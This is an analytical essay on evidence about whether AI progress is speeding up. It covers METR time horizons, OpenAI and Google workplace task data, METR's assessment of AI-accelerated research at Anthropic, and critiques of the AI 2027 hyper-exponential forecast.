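Capability can accelerate while growth in chips slows, because chips are only one of the things that produce it. If a quantity is the product of several others, its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

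growth of (chips × share used × efficiency) = growth of chips + growth of share + growth of efficiency

Slowing from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth removes 1.3 doublings a year. If the other two growth rates together rise by more than that, the product's growth speeds up. The share can't contribute for long, since it can't exceed 100%. A lasting acceleration would need efficiency to improve faster and faster, or chip growth to recover.

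The share can also change abruptly. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of graphics chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the fall because those models used more chips to begin with, so the total barely changed. An analyst using that week's data could have shown a sharp fall, a rise or almost no change, depending on which models they counted.

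A bend in one series is, by itself, weak evidence about "AI growth" as a whole. The computing power sold each quarter, the capacity to run agents and the scores of the best AI models are different quantities, and only the last two have shown signs of faster growth.

### How long a task AI can do at work

METR's tasks may also make progress look faster than it is in ordinary work, where nobody chooses tasks by how soon AI models might be able to do them. METR says that, like most benchmark builders, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years.

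In November 2026 the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. AI models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Naam found that the 80% horizons expected from METR's test were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

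These expected horizons, about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, are extrapolated using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Compared with that measured value, the gaps would be 27-fold and 15-fold, though Mythos is an older model.

Some of the gap is expected, because METR's human times come from people who are new to the code they work on, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI and Google estimate task lengths for people who know their systems, the remaining gap could be only three- or fourfold. METR also says on its chart page that most real work is messier than its tasks, and that AI models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. It expects horizons across all economically valuable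 work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

A difference in level doesn't show what shape the curve has. If workplace horizons grow at the same rate as METR's, doubling every 131 days, gaps of 33- and 41-fold amount to a delay of just under two years. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up such gaps. The more serious claim is that horizons at work are also growing more slowly.

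Google has published figures for only one period, according to Naam, so all the evidence on growth comes from OpenAI. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI system to classify researchers' sessions with coding agents. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably take, without timing anyone, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

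OpenAI updated the data on 18 November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) gives the success rates for two groups of longer tasks, shown in the first two rows of the table below. The other rows show the results of applying METR's success formula to these groups, treating every task in a group as having the length at the middle of the group's range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

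| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is between METR's doubling times for the records from 2019 and from 2023. The implied 80% horizon hardly grew. Both horizons come from the same four percentages, so much of the disagreement about growth may depend on the choice of threshold.

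This calculation is rough, especially for the 80% horizon, which is far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Because the published percentages are rounded, October's figure could be from 12 to 21 minutes and March's from 9 to 17. Naam's finding of slow growth at 80% also draws on OpenAI's results for shorter tasks.

The two horizons diverge because β fell, meaning a task's length became a weaker guide to whether the agent would succeed. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. Infobae reports that agents succeeded on 79% of requests to monitor training runs, but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished AI models. OpenAI had seen an extreme case of the weak link between length and success in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs. According to METR, a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, had no correlation with an AI model's success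 on it.

Impossible tasks have a similar effect. Suppose 10% of requests are too ambiguous for any AI model to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, a model then has to succeed on 89% of the rest. With β = 1, this halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by a fifth. If 20% of requests are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon. Naam's adjustment allows for this, and Naam says the uncertainty in the adjustment doesn't change the overall conclusions much. But impossible requests make the 80% horizon at work depend on how people write requests as well as on how capable AI is.

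One of the charts Naam criticises is by Todd, who estimated that the strongest AI models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. A month before Naam's article, Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* argued that most forecasts over the previous 18 months were too slow. This argument doesn't directly answer Naam's criticism, because forecasts of AI progress can be too slow even if the charts exaggerate how much of an ordinary job AI can do.

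OpenAI warned that part of the rise in success rates may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, which would bias estimates of the growth rate. If researchers learn which tasks suit agents and delegate more of those, success rates rise even when the AI hasn't improved. The rates understate improvement if researchers respond to better agents by delegating harder tasks of the same length. OpenAI's September report found that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which suggests that some of the second effect is present, but nobody has measured the size of either effect.

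## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

OpenAI's figures show how much of its researchers' work AI agents can do, but not whether its research as a whole has become faster. The best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which scores its models on the AECI, its in-house version of the ECI. Since late 2025, those scores have risen about twice as fast as before. It is less clear how much of the speed-up comes from AI and whether the pace is still rising.

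### One model and two breakpoints

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored far above the company's earlier models. Anthropic compared how fast its models' scores rose before and after a breakpoint. Growth increased 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, when the breakpoint was Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It increased 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, when the breakpoint was Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

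The two fitted lines rise by almost the same amount. The first, at 28.8 points a year, rises 10.6 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The second, at 67.4 points a year, rises 11.3 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The second is much steeper mainly because it covers two months instead of four and a half. Its slope also depends heavily on when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the announcement had come two months later, the same 11.3-point rise would have given a slope of 34 points a year and a speed-up of about 2.2-fold.

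Anthropic fitted a single line, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, a level the line would have reached about five months later. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. It didn't affect either speed-up estimate, because Anthropic's calculation used only record-setting models and Mythos Preview had already scored higher.

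Opus 4.7 wasn't a clean test of the trend either. Part of Mythos Preview's lead may come from its greater size, and Anthropic had little time to use Mythos Preview in developing Opus 4.7. So in April the scores fitted a one-off jump about as well as a faster trend.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI research at Anthropic was speeding up. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, counts of code and about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports as its main result that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace.

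The scores include three models that Anthropic had not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their codenames are Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a speed-up of 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

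These extra months of data count against a one-off jump. If growth had returned to 15.5 points a year after Mythos Preview, scores would have risen by about 19 points between Opus 4.5 and mid-October. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives METR's trend line a slope of 29 points a year, which implies a rise of about 26 points over the same period. However, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data quite well, which would make the lasting speed-up smaller but still substantial.

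The statistical interval covers only the growth of the index. METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the METR staff on the project shared this view, though they disagreed on some points. Beforehand, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute.

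METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This weakens the suggestion that Anthropic simply brought progress forward with an unusually large training run, at least as an explanation for the whole year. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but Infobae notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. METR also thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

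Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that revealing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore better treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders than as a measurement.

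Several other things could make the speed-up look larger than it is. The AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. The earlier pace may also have been unusually low. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, growth of 29 points a year would be only 1.45 times as fast. If METR chose October 2025 as the date of the change because the scores start rising faster then, the 95% interval is somewhat too narrow, as in Christiano's searches for a break.

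METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates may have risen again recently, further automation could speed up research more, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's before the assessment was over. In August it reported publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible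 that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.9 and 2.1 may matter a good deal for a company's safety rules, but it hardly changes the shape of the curve.

### One step or a continuing rise

If growth on the AECI stays 1.9 times as fast as before, time horizons should keep growing roughly exponentially, with about half the old doubling time. METR's result therefore fits piecewise exponential growth. It also fits continuing hyper-exponential growth, because METR compares only two average rates, which can't show whether the second rate is still rising.

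Suppose the score rose by 15 points in the year to October 2025 and by 29 in the year after. The pace may have jumped from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, or it may have risen steadily throughout both years.

| Points gained in the year to | One step | Steadily rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15 | 15 |
| October 2026 | 29 | 29 |
| October 2027 | 29 | 43 |

During the first two years, the two curves stay within 1.8 points of each other, which is about the same as the 1.6 to 1.7 point gaps dprkay found between unreleased and public models with the same dates. By October 2027, the curves would be 14 points apart, or nearly six months of progress even at the new pace. We could therefore learn much more about the shape from one more year of scores than we have from the last year.

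The existing scores show no clear rise in the pace of improvement within the year. The slope after Opus 4.5 was 28.8 points a year when Anthropic calculated it in April, and METR's trend line in November had almost the same slope. If the pace had been rising all along, the later figure should have been higher. But the large jump at Mythos Preview came early in the period, so it raised the first estimate and could hide a later acceleration.

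Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. The doubling of pace does not establish that the acceleration will compound. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment, which is more cautious. METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, so it sees a significant risk of still faster progress.

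### Staff reports of twelvefold productivity

Anthropic's employees believe that AI has made them much more productive, and their estimates keep rising. In November 2025, heavy users of Opus 4.5 gave a median estimate of twofold and a mean of more than threefold, according to figures that wunan passed on from METR's Hjalmar Wijk. In March 2026, the median was fourfold with Mythos Preview. By October, users of the strongest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

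METR treats the October answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and staff put little effort into answering. The survey about Mythos Preview had similar problems. It was an opt-in poll with 130 responses and fixed answer options, and the question included an example of a 1.25-fold gain, which may have influenced the answers. Anthropic itself warned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the company's model-use survey.

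People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. Tasks took them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet they thought AI had made them faster. AI has improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about self-reported speedups.

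A constant bias would not hide a trend. If every answer is four times too high, a rise from 4 to 12 is still a real tripling. But the bias may not be constant, because the people answering the polls changed, and so did their work. Employees who use AI for jobs they would never have done by hand may correctly report finishing them 12 times as fast, even though the jobs add little to the company's research.

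Greenblatt proposed a stricter definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A fourfold "serial labour acceleration" means that AI assistance is as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI, at everything from coding to meetings. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this in April 2026 and guessed, with low confidence, that the acceleration was about 1.55-fold.

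### What eight times as much code implies

Code output is a measure of productivity that doesn't rely on engineers' own estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

METR's Thomas Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for researchers as a whole. In the simplest version of the calculation, which Kwa stresses is a personal view that others at METR dispute, coding took up a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and code output has since risen by a factor M. If AI helps with nothing else, then

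researcher speed-up = M^β

With β = 0.5 and M = 8, researchers are 2.83 times as fast.

The formula assumes that more code can partly make up for less of everything else, such as planning experiments. Kwa found that this assumption matters little, since the overall speed-up stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of alternatives. If code and other work are strong complements, extra code is soon of little use without more of the other work. Researchers then spend less time coding, so output could have risen eightfold only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller hourly gain is enough to produce the same rise in output.

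The bigger uncertainty is how much the new code is worth. AI may help most with low-stakes code, which in Kwa's calculations lowers the speed-up to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers' completed work contained 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the speed-up to about 2. Researchers may also produce a lot of barely useful code because it has become easy or fun to write. Kwa's central estimate, which accounts for these possibilities, is a speed-up of about 2.5.

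### From faster researchers to faster progress

AI progress depends on compute as well as labour, so making researchers 2.5 times as fast speeds up progress by less than that. Kwa uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of progress rises with the 0.55th power of the labour speed-up if compute stays the same. Under this formula, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace.

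Cotra estimates that a much larger labour speed-up is required. Suppose that better algorithms and growing training compute each supply half of AI progress. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds of progress. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, the labour speed-up has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra puts the required labour speed-up at a factor of 4 to 9. Several months of faster progress have also used up easier ideas, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 by now. Anthropic has put it at about 40.

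Cotra points out that 10 is close to the 12 that staff report. The agreement is weak support for either number, because there are so many possible rates for converting a labour speed-up into faster progress. A true 12-fold labour speed-up would make progress 3.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, but only 1.6 times as fast under a formula of the same kind that matches Anthropic's figure of 40.

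Greenblatt's formula converts Kwa's estimate of 2.5 into an overall speed-up of about 1.7. This matches the share of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, though both estimates come from METR and concern the same company, so they are not fully independent. Both are well above the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to the blogger thezvi.

The timing only partly supports this account. Kwa gives code output per person for three successive quarters. Applying both formulas to each quarter's figure gives the following results.

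| Quarter | Code output compared with 2021–2024 | Implied researcher speed-up | Implied overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

By this calculation, AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3 in late 2025, when the AECI's growth was already accelerating towards twice its earlier rate. AI can therefore explain only part of the initial acceleration, which agrees with METR's view that other causes were important at first. AI's implied contribution then grew quickly, while the AECI's slope stayed about the same. Perhaps the other causes faded as AI's contribution grew, or perhaps much of the additional code did little for research.

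AI's contribution could also grow without raising the pace because ideas get harder to find, so research effort has to grow faster to sustain a faster pace. Suppose that effort used to double every year, and that algorithms now improve 2.5 times as fast. Effort then has to double 2.5 times a year, which is 5.7-fold growth. If hiring and new chips still only double it, AI has to multiply it by a further 2.8 every year. Staff could therefore truthfully report larger and larger gains from AI while progress continued at a constant rate.

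### A late boost from reasoning models

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an explanation of faster frontier progress that doesn't require AI to be speeding up research. The frontier's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, but nostalgebraist finds that this was an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models show no such change until late 2025, when their pace also suddenly doubled and then stayed roughly constant. This change appears on both Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's public one. Each company has doubled its pace once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice, as one might expect if AI assistance had added to the earlier speed-up. Anthropic may simply have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

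This explanation fits the sudden start better than AI assistance does. OpenAI's trend also gives it some support. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents heavily too, so if such agents had nearly doubled the pace of research everywhere, its trend should have bent a second time, but it shows little sign of that. However, Anthropic may have stronger agents or make better use of them.

METR saw data on reinforcement learning and training compute that nostalgebraist did not, and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both accounts could be partly right, since a late boost from reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could now be sustaining it. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't determine how much each contributed. Naam complains that Anthropic has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's on how AI performs in its everyday work,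 so even comparing the two companies is difficult. A second rise in Anthropic's pace would be more informative, because the late arrival of reasoning models could not easily explain both rises.

### Assistance and independent research

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than contributing on its own. According to McCandlish's summary of the assessment, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training without human help. But METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

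An AI assistant that writes code and runs experiments can make researchers much faster even if it never has a good idea of its own. But human ideas would become the bottleneck if AI kept speeding up everything else, so continued acceleration may depend on AI that can do research independently.

Anthropic's internal models may be improving faster at research than at other work. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month of progress. But on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. If research ability is improving faster than other abilities, the AECI could miss the early stages of a further acceleration.

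## How hyper-exponential forecasts have fared

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years, and the curve reached infinity on the date in the title. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

### A hyperbola fitted to world population

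With t as the calendar year, their formula was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner later used 1, with a constant C of 200 billion and an end date of 2025. In that version the growth rate is N/C, so it rises in proportion to population. A population of one billion grows by 0.5% a year, and a population of three billion grows by 1.5%.

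The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in 1993. Technology determines how many people the Earth can support, so population N is proportional to the level of technology A. Every person has some chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of A is proportional to N. N grows at the same rate as A, so its growth rate is also proportional to N, which gives the hyperbola. This feedback is plausible, though critics object that a few places, such as ancient Greece and Song China, produced most inventions while huge regions produced very few. It also fits the record. Von Hoerner's version implies that population takes 100 years to grow from one billion to two and 50 years to grow from two billion to four, and the actual times were 123 and 47 years.

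The next doubling of the world's population should have taken 25 years but took 48, from 1974 to 2022. Technology kept improving, but people who became richer and better educated had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to proportionally more people.

The table compares the 1960 formula with United Nations population figures, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
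| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

Population stayed above the curve for three decades after publication, so anyone who checked only the totals in 1990 would have thought the forecast was doing well. They could have seen the problem much earlier in the growth rate, which had been falling since about 1970 and by 1990 was under 2% a year, when the formula required 2.7%. Centuries of good fit had confirmed that the feedback existed, but couldn't be used to predict when it would stop.

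### Kokotajlo's argument for shrinking doublings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made the best-known case for hyper-exponential time horizons in March 2025, in a comment on METR's original results. He described an AI that can reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, but not tasks that take 160 years. On an exponential trend, it would need four more doublings, perhaps another two years of progress, before it could do the 160-year tasks. Kokotajlo found this absurd, since an AI that capable should be able to do tasks of any length as well as people can.

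A second version of the argument concerns skills. If an AI succeeds at short tasks and fails at longer ones, it must lack some skill that only the longer ones require. Kokotajlo thinks that going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks takes far fewer new skills than going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. If so, an AI that acquired skills at a constant rate would take less time for each doubling of the task length it can handle.

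The shape of the curve depends on how quickly the number of new skills needed for each doubling falls. If the first doubling takes 100 new skills and each later one takes 10% fewer, infinitely many doublings take only 1,000 skills in total, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. If the doublings instead take 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on (100 divided by the number of the doubling), they still get shorter, but the total has no limit. Growth is then roughly double exponential, and the horizon stays finite at every date. Kokotajlo assumes that people have a finite number of skills that AI lacks, which favours the first case.

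A reader of Todd's essay on acceleration gave the most direct reply, arguing that senior developers know things they didn't learn from shorter jobs. If general planning skills were enough, a junior developer who was good at tasks lasting several weeks would automatically be about as good as a senior one at guiding a million-line project for years.

This shows that long tasks need extra skills, but Kokotajlo's argument allows for some, as long as each doubling needs fewer new skills than the last. The AI 2027 team quantified the claim by suggesting that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is about 0.53, so this matches the 10% reduction per doubling. By the same ratio, a person who took four years to get from hour-long to week-long jobs would need only about two more to handle year-long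 ones. titotal doubted this for people and even more for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

The argument from infinite horizons has a different weakness, because METR's task lengths come only from successful attempts. Another commenter pointed out that Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in about seven years, but many others had tried and failed, so it isn't a task that mathematicians can do in seven years. An AI that succeeded on half of such tasks might be better than any person and still have a finite horizon. After this exchange, Kokotajlo was less confident in the argument and more interested in whether extending the horizon from one year to ten is easier than extending it from one hour to ten.

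The commenter also noticed that the reasoning can be circular. Someone might think that an exponential trend can never reach human-level AI, and conclude that the trend must speed up because human-level AI is coming. That conclusion rests on a belief about when such AI will arrive, so it can't also be a reason to expect that AI sooner.

### How the AI 2027 model used the argument

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines model, which supported the story, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that can do any coding task a leading company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply.

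The forecasters divided their probability among three curves:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Hyper-exponential (each doubling takes 10% less time) | 45% | 40% |
| Slower than exponential (each doubling takes 10% more time) | 10% | 10% |

All three started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, which METR had measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a central first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with Jurkovic's central estimate at 1.5 months of work and Lifland's at 10 years.

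On the exponential curve, going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months (about 250 working hours) takes 45 months, and going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes 73. On the hyper-exponential curve, the same increases take 29 and 37 months. The hyper-exponential curve therefore brings both dates forward and also reduces the effect of an 80-fold disagreement about the goal from 28 months to 8.

These figures leave out the model's further assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research. That assumption applied to all three curves, so even the "exponential" runs were hyper-exponential in calendar time.

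### titotal's critique and the team's answer

Besides the missing equation and the built-in end date, titotal criticised how the team chose the curve's parameters. The 10% reduction was one of the most influential numbers in the model, yet every hyper-exponential run used exactly that value, and the write-up barely explained why.

When companies start releasing AI models sooner after finishing them, release dates make progress look faster than it is. The team had originally cited these shorter delays as evidence that progress was accelerating. But if a company releases two models 12 months apart, the first 7 months after finishing it and the second 1 month after, it finished them 18 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

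titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the past. It implied that in 2022 AI had been slowing research down, to about 0.6 times its speed without AI. The team traced this to a bug. The multiplier for research speed was supposed to rise from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 with a superhuman coder, and to be 1.87 at the halfway point. The code made it 3.06. Fixing the bug delayed the central forecast by about nine months.

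The most damaging test of the choice of curve compared two fits to METR's data. One was the shrinking-doublings curve, with each doubling taking 8.4% less time than the one before, and the other had a growth rate that rose steadily with time. Both matched the past almost perfectly, but by 2030 the shrinking-doublings curve gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six plausible curves, with superhuman coders arriving in less than a year, in ten years, or never.

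In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the team said it liked the section with the six curves. It paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes but did not give up hyper-exponential growth. Lifland wrote that the 45% should have been higher. The recent speed-up in METR's data was admittedly weak evidence, so the case for hyper-exponential growth rested on the conceptual arguments.

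The team tried to answer the worry about very hard tasks with a thought experiment. Imagine human coders running 100 times as fast, with time for 100 independent attempts at a task. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% whenever p is at least 1.6%. If an AI were equivalent to these coders and could tell when it had succeeded, it would have an infinite 80% horizon unless people almost always failed at long tasks. This is a good argument that an AI far better than people could have an infinite horizon, but it doesn't establish how the horizon would grow before then. The team accepted that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon became infinite, though it thought this unlikely.

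The team also specified in its response that it expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially as a function of the logarithm of "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If effective compute grew more slowly, horizons could still grow exponentially in calendar time.

The two sides also disagreed about a strange result. A Reddit user had changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still put the median arrival of superhuman coders at 2035. The team replied that a weaker AI should also start with a longer doubling time because, in its theory, the difficulty of a doubling depends on the AI's current horizon. This is consistent, since going back 36 doublings at 10% each would make the first doubling take 16 years and put the end date 163 years away. But the reply extends the rule far beyond the range for which anyone has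 argued for it. Lifland's own intuition is that the acceleration becomes substantial only when horizons reach weeks or months, and that the formula is too aggressive at shorter ones.

### The AI 2027 curve against measured horizons

The AI 2027 website illustrated the forecast with a hyper-exponential line that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first AI model that METR measured at about that horizon, so the line was a little over three months early. But the line did not come from the forecasting model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction in doubling time with each doubling, instead of the model's 10%, and Lifland later agreed that the line did not represent the simulations well.

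A fairer test uses the written parameters, starts from a horizon of 15 minutes on 1 March 2025, and leaves out any speed-up from AI research. The last column shows how early or late each AI model was compared with the date when the hyper-exponential curve reached that model's horizon.

| AI model | Measured 80% horizon | Exponential | Hyper-exponential | Ahead or behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | 20 min | 19 min | 19 min | level |
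| GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 min | 33 min | 34 min | 2 months behind |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 1 h | 1 h 25 min | 1 h 40 min | 3 months behind |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 4 h | 1 h 55 min | 2 h 25 min | 2 months ahead |

The hyper-exponential curve has done better than its critics expected when GPT-5 came out, but so has the exponential. In April 2026 the two were about a third of a doubling apart, which is less than the error in one measurement. So far the comparison has mainly tested the starting pace that both curves assume, 4.5 months per doubling. By December 2027 it would test their shape much better, because the exponential would be at 40 hours and the hyper-exponential at about 1,500.

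METR changed its tasks, which complicates the comparison. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports new estimates that generally lie within the old confidence intervals, but *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines, takeoff, alignment and China* gives o3 an 80% horizon of 30 minutes on the new tasks, up from 20. If the curve's starting point is also raised by half, Opus 4.6 is five months behind the curve and Mythos Preview is level with it. METR also thinks that noise in its human completion times may make 80% horizons about 20% too short, though it is very unsure. Correcting the later measurements for this would move them forward by about a month.

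*Reevaluating AI 2027* argues that 80% horizons have grown more slowly since o3 than before it, and that the main error in AI 2027 was to expect hyper-exponential progress without new kinds of AI model. On the new tasks, the first claim holds from o3 to Opus 4.6, when the horizon doubled about every ten months, but from o3 to Mythos Preview it doubled about every four months. Whether growth slowed down or sped up therefore depends on whether Mythos Preview is included. Todd had called that model's result a key thing to watch and expected a horizon of about six hours. The result was four hours, well above Opus 4.6 but short of that estimate.

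### The team's later forecasts

The AI 2027 team first moved its dates later. Corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, plus a few of the team's own, moved the median date for a superhuman coder in Lifland's version of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. A revised version from May 2025 gave a roughly 90% chance that growth would eventually become hyper-exponential, but in many runs growth started out exponential and switched at a randomly chosen horizon. titotal objected that the recent speed-up was no longer evidence for hyper-exponential growth, since the model assumed exponential growth before the switch.

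In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model. The new forecast for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the original, mainly because the new model treated the automation of AI research differently. The team kept the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last, with a median reduction of 8%.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. The reasons for the change included METR's new tasks and the results for newer AI models, such as Opus 4.6.

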